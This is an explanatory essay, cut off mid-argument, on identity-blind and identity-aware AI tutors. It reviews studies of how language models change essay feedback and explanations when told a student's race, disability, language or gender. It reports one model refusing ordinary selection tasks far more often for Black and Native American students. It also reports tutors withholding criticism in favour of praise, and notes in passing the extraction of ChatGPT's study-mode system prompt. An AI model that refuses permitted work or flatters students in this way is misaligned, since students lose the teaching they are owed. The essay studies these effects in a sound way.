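# Identity-Blind and Identity-Aware Tutoring by Language Models, and How a Tutor's Pedagogical Stance Can Be Made Explicit and Accountable

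## What do identity-blind and identity-aware tutoring mean?

A language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of text, writes new text in response to the text it receives. Students use well-known language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini as tutors, for example to explain a step in algebra or comment on a draft. A tutor is identity-blind if the student's social identity, such as race or gender, makes no difference to the teaching. It is identity-aware if its developer has designed it to take that identity into account in at least some replies.

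The choice between the two already affects many students. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), and 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork. Of those users, 40% got feedback from the tool after writing their own answer. That is a little over a quarter of all American teenagers. Among the users, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT, and only 14% used a purpose-built tutor. Students also get AI tools through their schools. From 10 August 2026, Google (2026) opened Gemini in Classroom, the AI section of its software for setting and collecting schoolwork, to students of all ages whose schools allow it.

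### From the student's letter to the tutor's comment

When a student asks for comments, the developer's software puts the student's text into a longer text, the prompt, and the model replies to the whole prompt. The prompt begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer wrote before any student arrived. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI described ChatGPT's study mode, which leads students through problems step by step, as running on "custom system instructions" that it wrote with teachers and other specialists.

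A teacher can add a layer of instructions to a tutor. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a classroom tutor with three layers: a general model such as GPT-4o, a system prompt in which education researchers instructed the model to guide students rather than answer for them, and a prompt the teacher wrote for the whole class or for a group such as multilingual learners. Sixteen teachers used the tutor with 878 students. When the teacher's prompt ruled out direct answers, the rate at which the model gave final answers fell by 8.5 percentage points.

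The materials for the task come next. In Google's product, the prompt includes the assignment's title, its instructions and the class materials. The student's words follow, and some products add facts about the student from a school record or earlier conversations. These facts are in the same run of text as the student's essay, so a line such as "English learner" can affect any word of the reply, whether or not anyone intended it to.

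Take an eighth-grader who has to write to the school principal about whether the school should make community service compulsory. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used this assignment, together with one about a landform on Mars, when they ran 600 real student essays through four models. An imaginary student might write:

> i think everyone should have to do community service. Students who do it get better grades.

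Most teachers would notice two things here. The claim about grades has no support, and the "i" should be a capital.

### Every tutor has a stance

Two teachers can notice both things and still write very different comments. Tan and colleagues sorted the wording of feedback by what it comments on, how it judges the work and how it addresses the student, and those three parts make a workable definition of a tutor's pedagogical stance. The teachers may differ in whether they correct only the "i" or ask about the grades first, whether they call the claim "vague" or "interesting", and whether they introduce the same correction with "fix this" or "you might consider". A stance is the consistent pattern across many such comments, so a single comment is weak evidence of it.

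An experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests that a tutor with no information about the student still has a stance, and not a neutral one. The baseline prompt gave the model the role of a middle school English teacher and asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs", without describing the student. The researchers then measured how much of the feedback came from a list of twenty words, such as "spelling", "unclear" and "proofread", that distinguished feedback to students whom the prompt described as below the class's standards. These words made up 10.6% of the baseline feedback, excluding function words and words about the essay topics. The share was 2.4 percentage points higher when the prompt placed the student below the standards and 4.3 points lower when it placed the student above them, so the baseline feedback was closer to the weak student's than to the strong student's.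 The comparison is imperfect because the list also includes words like "should" and "explain" that appear in almost any feedback. But the result fits Tan's description of the baseline comments to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, as rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

In July 2025, part of the stance that ChatGPT's study mode took towards an unknown student was written in its instructions. Willison (2025), in the blog post *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, got ChatGPT to print these instructions and got the same text from several attempts. They direct the model to ask for the student's goals or grade level and, if the student doesn't answer, to aim explanations at a 10th-grade student. They also call for a "warm, patient, and plain-spoken" manner. An eighth-grader who ignores the question therefore gets explanations pitched two years too high. Someone chose this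 default, though it may be a sensible one. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. Behaviour that comes from training leaves no written instructions for outsiders to extract.

### Student attributes and how they reach the model

A student attribute is any fact about a student that a tutor may have or infer. Tan and colleagues group the attributes they tested into learning needs, social identity, and socio-psychological attributes. The learning needs are low achievement, a learning disability, and designation as an English language learner, which means the school has identified the student as still learning English. Social identity covers race, ethnicity, and gender. Motivation is the only socio-psychological attribute they tested, but confidence and anxiety would presumably also belong in that category.

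Strictly defined, identity-blindness concerns only social identity. A tutor can disregard race entirely and still adapt to what the student got wrong yesterday, and tests by Khan Academy, the non-profit behind the tutor Khanmigo, suggest that it should. Khanmigo's prompt contained the problem the student was working on but not how the student had been doing. When the developers added a summary of recent right and wrong answers, students' success on the next problem, without help, improved by 3.4% across 608,000 tutoring threads. Pointing out prerequisite skills the student had yet to master, and offering a short review, led to a 2.7% improvement. The next problem in the same session is too soon to show much about learning, but the tests were large and the information they used reveals little about who the student is.

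These groups overlap. Disability is a reason for extra time on a test and, for many people, also part of their identity. English-learner status describes a need for instruction, but in American schools it tends to correlate with ethnicity and home language, so a tutor that responds to the status may be responding indirectly to identity.

Information about a student's identity enters the prompt most simply as a label that a teacher types. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, analysed more than 140,000 messages from a platform for teachers. Teachers often described their learners as below grade level, gifted, English learners or in special education, and 43.3% of the conversations attended to student needs in some way. Teachers are unlikely to type in a student's race, however, as The Hechinger Report observes.

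If software can read a school's records, though, nobody has to type in information about students. Mennuti (2026), in *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, announced a link between Gemini and Google Classroom that uses existing assignments and grades, and a planned connection through which other companies' education software could use the same context. The link is for users over 18, so in schools it mainly serves teachers, who can ask it how students did on earlier work and have it draft different materials for different students. Google, in *Make Gemini more helpful and relevant to your teaching goals* (2026), said the link would be on by default for education customers. Grades are not demographic details like race or gender, but Tan and colleagues point out that learning management systems, the software in which schools keep coursework and student data, can hold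 both.

Stored memory is another route, and students may forget about it. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a student once asked for help with an essay about growing up deaf, ChatGPT could draw on that in a later conversation about chemistry. OpenAI lets users review the sources behind a personalised reply, but warns that the list may be incomplete. Some students supply such facts on purpose. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers with a formal plan for special education or disability support had set up or adjusted an AI tool to suit their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without one.

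That leaves proxies, features from which a model can infer an attribute that nobody stated. A name is one, and ChatGPT may use the name on the account when its access to chat history is on. The style and content of the student's writing are also proxies. If the eighth-grader supports the letter's argument by mentioning translating for a grandmother at the clinic, a model can infer something about home language. A developer can leave out the name and the record but has to include the letter, since the student wants comments on it.

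### Four designs that people call "blind"

Suppose the school's record lists the student who wrote the letter as Hispanic and as an English learner who speaks Spanish at home. The tutor's developer must choose among four quite different ways to handle that record.

One is to keep it out of the prompt. This is input blindness, and the tutor might comment:

> You say that students who do service get better grades. What have you seen that makes you think so? An example would help convince your principal. Also, "I" needs a capital.

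Another is to leave the record in the prompt and promise that the reply will not change with it. This is called output invariance. The comment should be the same as the one above, but the promise is different and is checked differently. A tester can submit the letter with two versions of the record that differ in only one entry, called a counterfactual pair, and compare the replies over many runs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Either input blindness or output invariance can hold without the other. A model without the record may still infer the student's home language from the letter and respond to it, while a model that has the record may write exactly what it would have written anyway.

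Under a design that might go by the name of written variation, the record is in the prompt together with rules about what may change. The rules could be these: for an English learner, give the reason for a language correction in one sentence, with a comparison to the home language if that helps; always comment on claims and evidence; let race and gender change nothing. The comment becomes:

> You say that students who do service get better grades. What have you seen that makes you think so? An example would help convince your principal. On a smaller point, the English word "I" always takes a capital, even in the middle of a sentence, unlike "yo" in Spanish.

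The question about evidence is unchanged, and only the grammar note is different. A parent who objects to the note can point to the rule behind it. Whether this tutor counts as identity-aware depends on whether home language is a learning need or part of a social identity, which is where the boundary was unclear. If the developer deletes every permitted change from the rules, they require output invariance.

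The last possibility is unwritten variation: the record is in the prompt and no instruction covers it. The prompts in *Marked Pedagogies* took this form. Tan and colleagues added a sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" to the baseline prompt and left the rest to the model. For the imaginary letter the result might be:

> Great start! Remember to capitalise "I". This is an important rule in English grammar.

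The claim about grades is gone. GPT-4o actually wrote the closing sentence, for a student described in the prompt as an English learner. For a student described as Asian, the same model recommended the capital letter as a way "to show self-respect and attention to detail". These comments may well be bad teaching, but nobody can show that they break the tutor's rules, because the tutor has no written rules.

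A company could plausibly describe each of these tutors to a school as blind. It might mean that the prompt never includes race, that the company's tests found no difference in the replies, or that the replies change with English-learner status but not with race. It might also mean only that no one instructed the model to do anything about race, which doesn't protect students because the replies can vary by race without a written instruction.

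Tan and colleagues write that a stance that shifts with the student is "not inherently undesirable" and may be preferable to blindness, provided that developers make it "explicit and accountable". On a natural reading, "explicit" means that people outside the company can find out what the tutor does differently and for whom. "Accountable" means that somebody has to justify those differences and change them when the justification fails. This is a case for variation under written rules, which the experiment did not test. It compared models that had a label but no rule for using it with models that had a different label or none. *Marked Pedagogies* therefore leaves open whether a tutor with good written rules would serve the eighth-grader better than a blind one. The answer depends on what the rules require and whether the model follows them.

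## What do language models now do when told who a student is?

Language models usually change what they write when a prompt describes the student without saying how to use the description, even if the student's work is identical. Researchers have measured this in comments on essays, tutoring conversations, and explanations of maths and science. They broadly agree that gender matters less than most other labels, but disagree about race and disability.

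### Three prompts for each essay

Tan and colleagues ran the fullest test on student writing. They used 600 essays, half of them letters about community service and half about the Mars landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B) commented on the essays under the baseline prompt and then again with one sentence added. Some of the added sentences were "marked", a linguist's term for a form that signals a departure from the default, as "female doctor" does beside "doctor". A marked prompt added an attribute that American schools tend to treat as a departure from the norm, for example "The student is Black / African American." The matching comparative prompt added "The student is White."

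The researchers compared feedback for low-achieving and high-achieving students, for female and male students, and for unmotivated and motivated ones. No prompt described a contrasting group for English learners or students with a learning disability, so the researchers compared feedback for these two groups with the baseline.

Since the essay never changes, a consistent difference between the comments from two prompts must come from the added sentence. Replies vary randomly, so one pair proves little, but the baseline prompt alone produced 2,400 sets of comments. Tan and colleagues call the consistent shifts they found "marked pedagogies".

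### Finding the words that a label adds

To find these shifts, the researchers looked for words that were unusually common under one prompt. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of times any other word appears. The log-odds ratio compares the odds in two sets of feedback:

log-odds ratio = ln (odds in the marked feedback ÷ odds in the comparison feedback)

It is zero when the word is equally common in both, and positive when the marked feedback uses it more.

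Suppose each set has 10,000 words. "Grammar" appears 60 times in the marked feedback and 20 times in the comparison, while "semicolon" appears three times in the marked feedback and once in the comparison. Both ratios are about 3, but four occurrences of "semicolon" are very little evidence of a real difference. The problem is worse for a word that appears three times in the marked feedback and never in the comparison, because its ratio is infinite.

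A Dirichlet prior fixes the infinite ratio by adding to each set some imaginary text in which every word is as common as it is in the two sets combined. If the imaginary text has 1,000 words, "grammar" gains four appearances in each set and "semicolon" gains a fifth of one. Both ratios shrink to about 2.7. The researchers then divided each log-odds ratio by its standard error to get a z-score, which is 4.1 for "grammar" and 0.9 for "semicolon". They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score above 1.96 (or below −1.96, for words that the label made rarer), so they would keep "grammar" but not "semicolon".

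They repeated this for each model and removed function words and words about the essay topics. From the words that were distinctive in more than one model they took the top twenty for each label. Concentration, the measure behind the earlier figure of 10.6% for baseline feedback, is then simple:

concentration = 100 × (words from the label's list ÷ all words counted)

The table gives the results for the other seven labels as changes from the baseline, with the essay's score, the real student's background, the assignment and the model held constant.

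| Label in the prompt | Some of its distinctive words | Baseline concentration | Change with the label | Change with the comparative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, tense, verb, mistake | 4.9% | +3.8 points | none tested |
| Learning disability | try, great, let's, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 points | none tested |
| Unmotivated | let's, why, interesting, love | 5.8% | +4.3 points | motivated: +1.0 |
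| Black | powerful, systemic, stereotype, great | 1.0% | +1.9 points | White: +0.4 |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English, polished | 1.7% | +2.0 points | White: +0.3 |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | 2.4% | +1.4 points | White: +0.3 |
| Female | love, empathy, wonderful, feel | 6.1% | +0.6 points | male: −0.4 |

### What the comments looked like

The English-learner label made words from its list 78% more common, raising them from about five to about nine in every hundred words counted. The words "evidence", "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became less common. A typical comment with the label was "The correct spelling is 'technology'." Without it, GPT-4o was more likely to write something like "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim."

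The learning-disability label led to praise and simplification. GPT-4o opened one comment with "Great start to your argument!" and then recommended splitting a sentence into shorter ones.

Feedback with the Hispanic label resembled feedback for English learners. The words listed for it included "English", "vocabulary" and "verb", although the prompt gave no information about the student's English. GPT-4o also suggested that one writer might mention "family responsibilities". Feedback with the Asian label referred to respect, education and cultural background.

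With the Black label, comments turned to personal experience and social change. GPT-4o wrote to one writer, "Your personal story is powerful!", and GPT-3.5-turbo suggested explaining how service could empower "young Black leaders". The words "evidence", "unclear", "spelling" and "grammar" appeared less often than with the White label, so criticism of both argument and mechanics seems to have declined. Tan and colleagues interpret this as positive feedback bias (more praise for the same work) and feedback withholding (a lack of substantive criticism), two terms from research on human teachers.

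The Black label increased the use of words like "systemic" and "stereotype" by 180%, a large percentage because these words were rare to begin with. It added half as many words as the English-learner label. The White label also raised the concentration of words from the Black list, by about a third. Any mention of race seems to bring some racial vocabulary into the feedback, which is a reason to doubt that a developer could treat "White" as a neutral setting.

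The gender effects were small, but some comments were strange. Llama-3.1 8B wrote "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" for a student described as female, and GPT-3.5-turbo referred to "girls like us".

Motivation is harder to judge. The unmotivated label produced the largest change in the table, and much of it was added encouragement. Sparks (2026) reported in the Education Week article *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that these students also got more basic edits, such as spelling and grammar. The word lists suggest the opposite, since "correct", "grammatical" and "formal" were less common for unmotivated students than for motivated ones, while "why", "how" and "explain" were more common. A teacher might well choose to ask a reluctant writer for reasons before correcting punctuation.

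The labels often affected the feedback about ten times as much as the characteristics of the real student or the essay did. The models applied the same pattern to every student with the same label. *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (Tan, 2026) contrasts this with a teacher who knows the student and decides case by case whether there is good reason to lead with encouragement or concentrate on mechanics.

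### How far to trust the word counts

The concentration figures are partly circular, because the researchers picked the words that a label made more common and then measured how common those words were in the same feedback. An increase was therefore certain for English learners and students with a learning disability, and very likely for the other labels. The size of the increase is still informative, but this method tends to exaggerate it because some words make the list by chance. With thousands of comments, chance probably plays a small part.

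A better test would pick the words from the community-service letters and measure them in the Mars essays. Tan and colleagues did not do this, but they made separate lists for the two assignments. For learning needs and motivation, 63–72% of the top words were the same on both lists. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24–38%, or roughly five to eight words out of twenty. They point out that many of the other words were near-synonyms. Even so, the exact figures for identity labels probably depend heavily on the assignment, because a letter about community service invites remarks about family and leadership that an algebra problem would not.

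Word shares alone also cannot show that a model withheld criticism. A model might write four comments about argument and two about grammar for an unlabelled student, and four about argument and six about grammar for an English learner. "Evidence" would then make up a smaller share of the words written to the English learner, even though that student had lost no advice about evidence. Counts of each kind of comment would settle the question, but the paper's main results do not include them. The quoted comments are consistent with withholding, but the researchers selected them as illustrations.

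Sparks contrasts a high achiever who is praised for "a compelling argument" with a struggling writer who gets spelling corrections, and tells readers that the writing samples were identical. But the praise came from Llama-3.3 70B and the corrections from GPT-4o. The two comments show typical wording under each label, and should not be read as one model's responses to the same writing under different labels.

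As Sparks notes, the study left out the newest models of June 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have released others since. No student read the feedback or revised an essay with it, so its effect on learning is unknown.

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested how some newer models respond to a student's gender. They used 600 student essays and told each model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. They converted the models' comments into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distance between the versions. They also ran some prompts twice, unchanged, to check for random variation.

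The comments for John and Emily differed by more than chance in three of the six models. The effect was about 0.2 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and 1.1 for Llama-3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no detectable difference. This suggests that sensitivity to an explicit gender label is not inevitable and may have declined in some newer models. However, the measure can count a greeting to Emily instead of John as a difference even if the advice is the same.

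### Tutoring conversations

An essay comment is a single reply, but a tutor has to respond to what the student says next. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors in such conversations. Two were small general models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The third, TutorRL-7B, was the Qwen model further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that scored well as tutoring. The other two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was specialised for reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

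The question bank held 907 maths problems and up to 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. GPT-5-mini was given only 272 maths problems and 150 questions in each science, to save money. Another copy of LLaMA-3.1-8B played the student, with instructions to struggle, make mistakes, lose interest and ask for the answer. Only the tutor's prompt contained the label, so any consistent difference had to begin with the tutor.

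There were nine labels in four groups: female or male; native-born or immigrant; a first language of English or another language; and a low-income, middle-class or high-income family. Each conversation covered one question with one label and lasted at most ten turns. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, then assessed each tutor turn on five points:

- Did the tutor recognise the student's mistake?
- Did the tutor give away the answer?
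- Did the tutor set a specific step for the student to work out?
- Did the turn leave the student with a concrete task?
- Did the tutor soften the correction?

Three people also assessed 180 turns, and their agreement with the judge ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The judge was weakest when the tutor asked a question and then answered it in the same turn, because it sometimes gave credit for such questions. That error should affect both groups about equally.

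#### The rank-biserial correlation

Zhao and colleagues compared conversations about the same question, so a hard question counted equally for both groups. They tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, and reported a rank-biserial correlation, r, as the effect size. Here is an invented example with five questions, where each score is the share of the student's mistakes that the tutor recognised.

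| Question | First language English | Another first language | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 1 |

The ranks of the positive differences add up to 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, and those of the negative differences to 3 + 1 = 4. So:

r = (11 − 4) ÷ (11 + 4) = 0.47

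The value of r would be 1 if every difference favoured the students with English as a first language, and −1 if every difference favoured the other students. A value near zero means the differences balance out.

The statistic r does not measure how much worse the teaching was, because dividing every difference in the table by ten would leave r at 0.47. The formula also drops questions with no difference, so r can be large even if the tutor treated both groups alike on most questions.

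#### Who got the better tutoring?

The researchers averaged the absolute value of r across the five teaching measures and treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. The largest average was 0.28, for first language when the DeepSeek model taught physics. The average was 0.22 for immigration with the same model and subject, and 0.21 for first language with GPT-5-mini.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that language and immigration produce larger gaps than gender and family income. Across all fifteen combinations of tutor and subject, the average gap is 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for immigration, 0.10 for income and 0.08 for gender. These averages support the conclusion for first language, but immigration is level with income, and its inclusion in the conclusion rests on a few large results.

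Absolute values also do not show which group got better tutoring. When the DeepSeek model taught physics, one language group got more guided steps (r = 0.23) and more concrete tasks (0.24), but the tutor recognised that group's mistakes much less often (−0.63). In chemistry, the same group got less of all three. The paper does not specify which language group a positive number favours, so a school could not tell from these results whether its students with another first language would get better or worse tutoring. The answer might also differ between physics and chemistry.

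Chance also raises the average absolute difference. Positive and negative differences cancel in an ordinary average, but absolute values don't, so their average is above zero even if a label changes nothing. With no ties, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.04 for 500 questions and about 0.075 for 150. Ties would push it higher. GPT-5-mini's gaps in maths, between 0.05 and 0.08, are about what one would expect from 272 questions and no bias. The DeepSeek model's 0.28 is far above the chance level.

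Until Zhao and colleagues explain an odd pattern in the paper's confidence intervals, the intervals are a poor guide to which gaps are real. In the tables, the distance from r to either end of its interval is always about 0.1 plus 0.4 times the absolute value of r, up to a maximum of 0.28, whether there are 150 questions or 907. The paper describes these as bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data and should get narrower as the number of questions grows.

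#### Do better tutors treat students more equally?

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that capability and fairness are largely unrelated. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they call the smallest and weakest model, passed the 0.10 threshold in only one of its twelve combinations of subject and student group, while Qwen2.5-7B passed it in seven. But the paper has no score for how well each tutor taught, and LLaMA-3.1-8B is slightly larger than the two 7-billion-parameter models. Five tutors would also be too few to establish a relationship. The results show that a buyer cannot assume a larger or newer model will be fairer.

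The comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B is more informative, since TutorRL-7B is a retrained version of Qwen2.5-7B. In physics, reinforcement learning reduced the gap in softened corrections from 0.29 to 0.16 but increased the gap in recognising mistakes from 0.15 to 0.21. The first-language gap grew in all three subjects and doubled in maths, from 0.07 to 0.14. Averaged over every group and subject, the gaps fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. This small change is unsurprising if, as seems likely, the training rewarded the quality of the teaching and not its consistency across students.

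### Simpler explanations for some students

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) examined the difficulty of the explanations that nine models, including GPT-4o, chose or wrote when given 27 student characteristics. In one task, the model chose among ready-made explanations at several levels. In another, it wrote its own, and the researchers scored the text with three readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length and word length to estimate an American school grade.

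Income and disability made the most difference, and race and gender the least. The bias did not always follow the stereotype. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for students described as disabled but wrote simpler explanations for them. Its examples could be crude. It explained exchange rates to a low-income student by trading apples for oranges, and to a high-income student by mentioning international business. Llama 3.1 405B sometimes refused to choose. It refused more than 90% of the time for students described as Black or Native American and less than 20% of the time for everyone else, so a safeguard against stereotyping also led it to treat students differently.

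Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested language models on student profiles that combine several attributes, as real students do. They wrote 100 profiles for India and 100 for the United States. An Indian profile might combine caste, family income, disability, type of college and language of instruction. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B chose or wrote explanations of maths and science problems for each profile.

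Income had the most pervasive effect, which was significant in every model and both countries. GPT-4o-mini wrote at a grade level of 11.1 for high-income Indian students and 10.7 for low-income ones. The gap was 0.6 grades for the American profiles. Across models and tasks, the income effect ranged from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. The paper describes medium of instruction as the largest single effect in India, but the range it reports for that attribute is lower, at 0.14 to 0.26. Differences by race, caste and gender were mostly not significant.

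The paper's headline figure is a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles. The effect of a single attribute is usually well under a grade. Gupta and colleagues also argue that disadvantages compound, so that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The better evidence for this is that the penalty for disability ranged from 0.54 to 1.06 grades depending on the student's caste category. They also point out that grade levels spread out as they add attributes to the profile, but this would happen even if each attribute only added its own effect.

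It is also unclear which grade level is best for learning, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about it. A higher level is not automatically a privilege. In one example, Qwen explained a circuit problem to a wealthy student at an elite institute at grade 18.7, and to a poor, disabled, rural student at grade 8.4. The first explanation has longer sentences, and part of its score comes from a long-winded opening about the student's "prestigious institution". Both explanations find the voltage across the capacitor by subtracting 100 from 200, which is wrong for alternating current.

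*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a study of disability, looked more directly at the content that students lose. It put 500 questions to five open-weight models. Some of the prompts also contained a short disclosure by the user, such as "I am deaf and rely on captions." No disclosure included a request for a simpler answer.

In one case, a user asked how to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Without a disclosure, the model gave a full derivation. When the user had earlier asked about screen reader settings, the model gave no equations and compared an option to an insurance policy. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so the model had no reason to leave out the mathematics for a blind student.

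On average, disclosure lowered the reading level by 0.86 grades, from 12.7 to 11.8. This measure is more trustworthy than the paper's main index, which counts losses of technical content and ignores gains. Two answers to the same prompt would differ a little, and the index would count some of that difference as loss. The researchers generated only one answer for each condition, so they cannot tell how much of the index is due to chance. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but only on prompts that had already produced large effects in the other models. The newer models can evidently simplify in this way, but how often they do is unknown.

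### Where the results conflict

The disagreement about race may come mainly from what the researchers measured. Tan and colleagues counted words and found clear racial patterns, while Gupta and colleagues and Weissburg and colleagues measured difficulty and found little. Both findings can be right, since "Consider how this helps your community" and "Consider what evidence supports this" have almost the same reading level, but only the second helps the student with the argument. Upadhyay and colleagues found something similar in physics, where answers lost the most formulas while the reading level hardly changed. An audit that relies on readability could therefore pass a tutor that gives students of different races quite different advice. The tasks also differ, and a persuasive letter gives a model more opportunities to make cultural remarks than a physics problem does.

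The average effects of gender are small, but two studies found opposite differences in tone. In the word lists from *Marked Pedagogies*, "consider" and "may" were more common for female students, which suggests gentler, more optional advice. Du and colleagues found more wording that left the choice to the writer when the cues were male, and more controlling wording when they were female. The two teams used different essays and mostly different models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

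The studies also disagree about the effect of names. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha and Juan, the effects were smaller and less consistent. *EduFair-Bench* found that names produced gaps about as large as explicit labels did, averaging 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. But Zhao and colleagues used only four names, so a reaction to the name "Wei" could look like a reaction to Asian students in general. Tan and colleagues searched only for words that the explicit labels had brought out, so they would have missed any other change that a name caused.

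The conflict over disability has the most direct consequence for developers. In the audit of India and the United States, most models wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. GPT-4o-mini's were 0.76 grades simpler on American profiles. But GPT-OSS-20B wrote more complex explanations for disabled students in the Indian profiles. If a developer instructed GPT-4o-mini to stop simplifying and later switched to GPT-OSS-20B to save money, the old instruction might make the new model's bias worse.

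## What are the arguments for an identity-blind tutor?

The simplest remedy for these shifts would be a tutor whose comments do not depend on race or gender. The four main arguments for building one do not all support the same design. For example, equal treatment requires only output invariance, while the evidence about human teachers is a reason to keep information about race and gender out of the prompt.

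### The same work deserves the same comment

Suppose two eighth-graders hand in the same letter about community service, word for word, and one of them is Black and the other White. The argument from equal treatment goes like this:

1. A comment on a letter is a judgement about the letter and what would improve it.
2. Identical letters have the same strengths and weaknesses.
3. The writer's race is neither a strength nor a weakness of the letter.
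4. So the two students should get the same comment.

Computer scientists have formalized this principle as a "disparate treatment" constraint, under which a model may not decide differently in two cases that differ only in a demographic variable such as race (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, 2023). A language model's wording varies from run to run, so the workable requirement is that race makes no consistent difference to its responses.

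The obvious objection to the first premise is that a comment is also help for a person, and two people can need different help with the same sentence. Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes equal treatment, which gives everyone the same share of something, from treatment as an equal, which shows everyone the same concern. In Dworkin's example, a parent has one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the dose would treat the children equally but would not show them equal concern. Similarly, one student may type a lowercase "i" out of habit and another because they don't know the rule, and the comment "use a capital" is enough help only for the first.

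A defender of equal treatment can reply that the tutor should judge both letters the same way but may vary the help it gives. Both students made a claim about grades without supporting it, and this matters more than the lowercase "i" in both letters. Only the explanation of the capital "I" should vary, depending on what each student knows about English, which race and gender do not reveal. This reply weakens the original principle, requiring only that any difference between two comments on the same work have a reason connected with learning. It would allow the comparison with Spanish for a student who needs it, but not a comment that leaves out the question about evidence.

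Even the original principle sets no standard for how good the comments must be, so a tutor that never asked any student for evidence would satisfy it.

### Treating students as individuals

The argument from equal treatment compares two students, while another argument concerns what a tutor may justifiably assume about a single student from a statistic about the student's group. Suppose that students in some ethnic group do, on average, have more trouble than others with supporting their claims.

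1. The average is weak evidence of what any one student in the group needs.
2. A tutor that acts on it will give the wrong help to students who differ from the average.
3. Students are entitled to have a tutor judge them on their own work, and not on the work of people who resemble them.
4. So the tutor should not act on group membership, even if the statistic is true.

Official categories make the problem worse because they are broad. Baker and colleagues note that in Seattle, nearly 40% of the students recorded as "Black / African-American" speak a language other than English at home. A tutor that assumed from the label that a student was a native English speaker would be wrong about these students. Baker and colleagues argue that a model that relies heavily on such categories may predict better for typical members of a group but worse for atypical ones.

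Philosophers disagree about whether the tutor also wrongs the student. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu discusses a waiter who predicts from accurate statistics that a Black diner will leave a small tip. Basu argues that such a belief can wrong the diner even though the evidence supports it.

The main objection comes from Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), which argues that all judgements about individuals rest on generalisations. A teacher who reads "Students who do it get better grades" and concludes that the writer needs help with evidence is generalising from earlier students who wrote similar sentences. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's article *We Are All Different* (2011) goes further, arguing that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include group membership.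 On this account, a tutor that ignored a true and relevant statistic would be treating the student less as an individual.

One reply is that some evidence deserves special attention. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), argues that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives through their choices. A student's draft is evidence of this kind, unlike the student's race. But this argument does not fully justify identity-blindness, because a tutor could give the draft its full weight and still take some account of race.

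The better reply, I think most teachers would recognise, is that the statistic soon stops mattering. Here is an invented example. Suppose 40% of the students in group A and 30% of those in group B need help with evidence. Suppose also that an unsupported claim is nine times as likely in a letter from a student who needs this help as in a letter from one who doesn't, whichever group the student belongs to. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that a student needs help by nine:

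Group A: (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 9 = 6.0, or a probability of 86%

Group B: (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 9 = 3.9, or a probability of 79%

One letter has reduced the gap between the groups from ten percentage points to about six. If a second letter with the same fault counts as independent evidence, it brings the probabilities to 98% and 97%, and both students should clearly get the help. The group average is most useful before the tutor has seen any work, and the tutor can get some by setting a question.

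The example assumes that the same sentence is equally informative in both groups. That may be false for grammar, since one student's slip may be standard usage in another's dialect. The arithmetic is therefore more convincing for evidence and reasoning than for language.

### Knowing who the student is can distort feedback

Universities that mark exams anonymously do so partly because they don't trust markers to ignore a name. The same reasoning applies to tutoring:

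1. People who know a student's race often change their feedback for reasons that have nothing to do with the work.
2. These changes can cost the student useful criticism.
3. Good intentions do not reliably prevent them.
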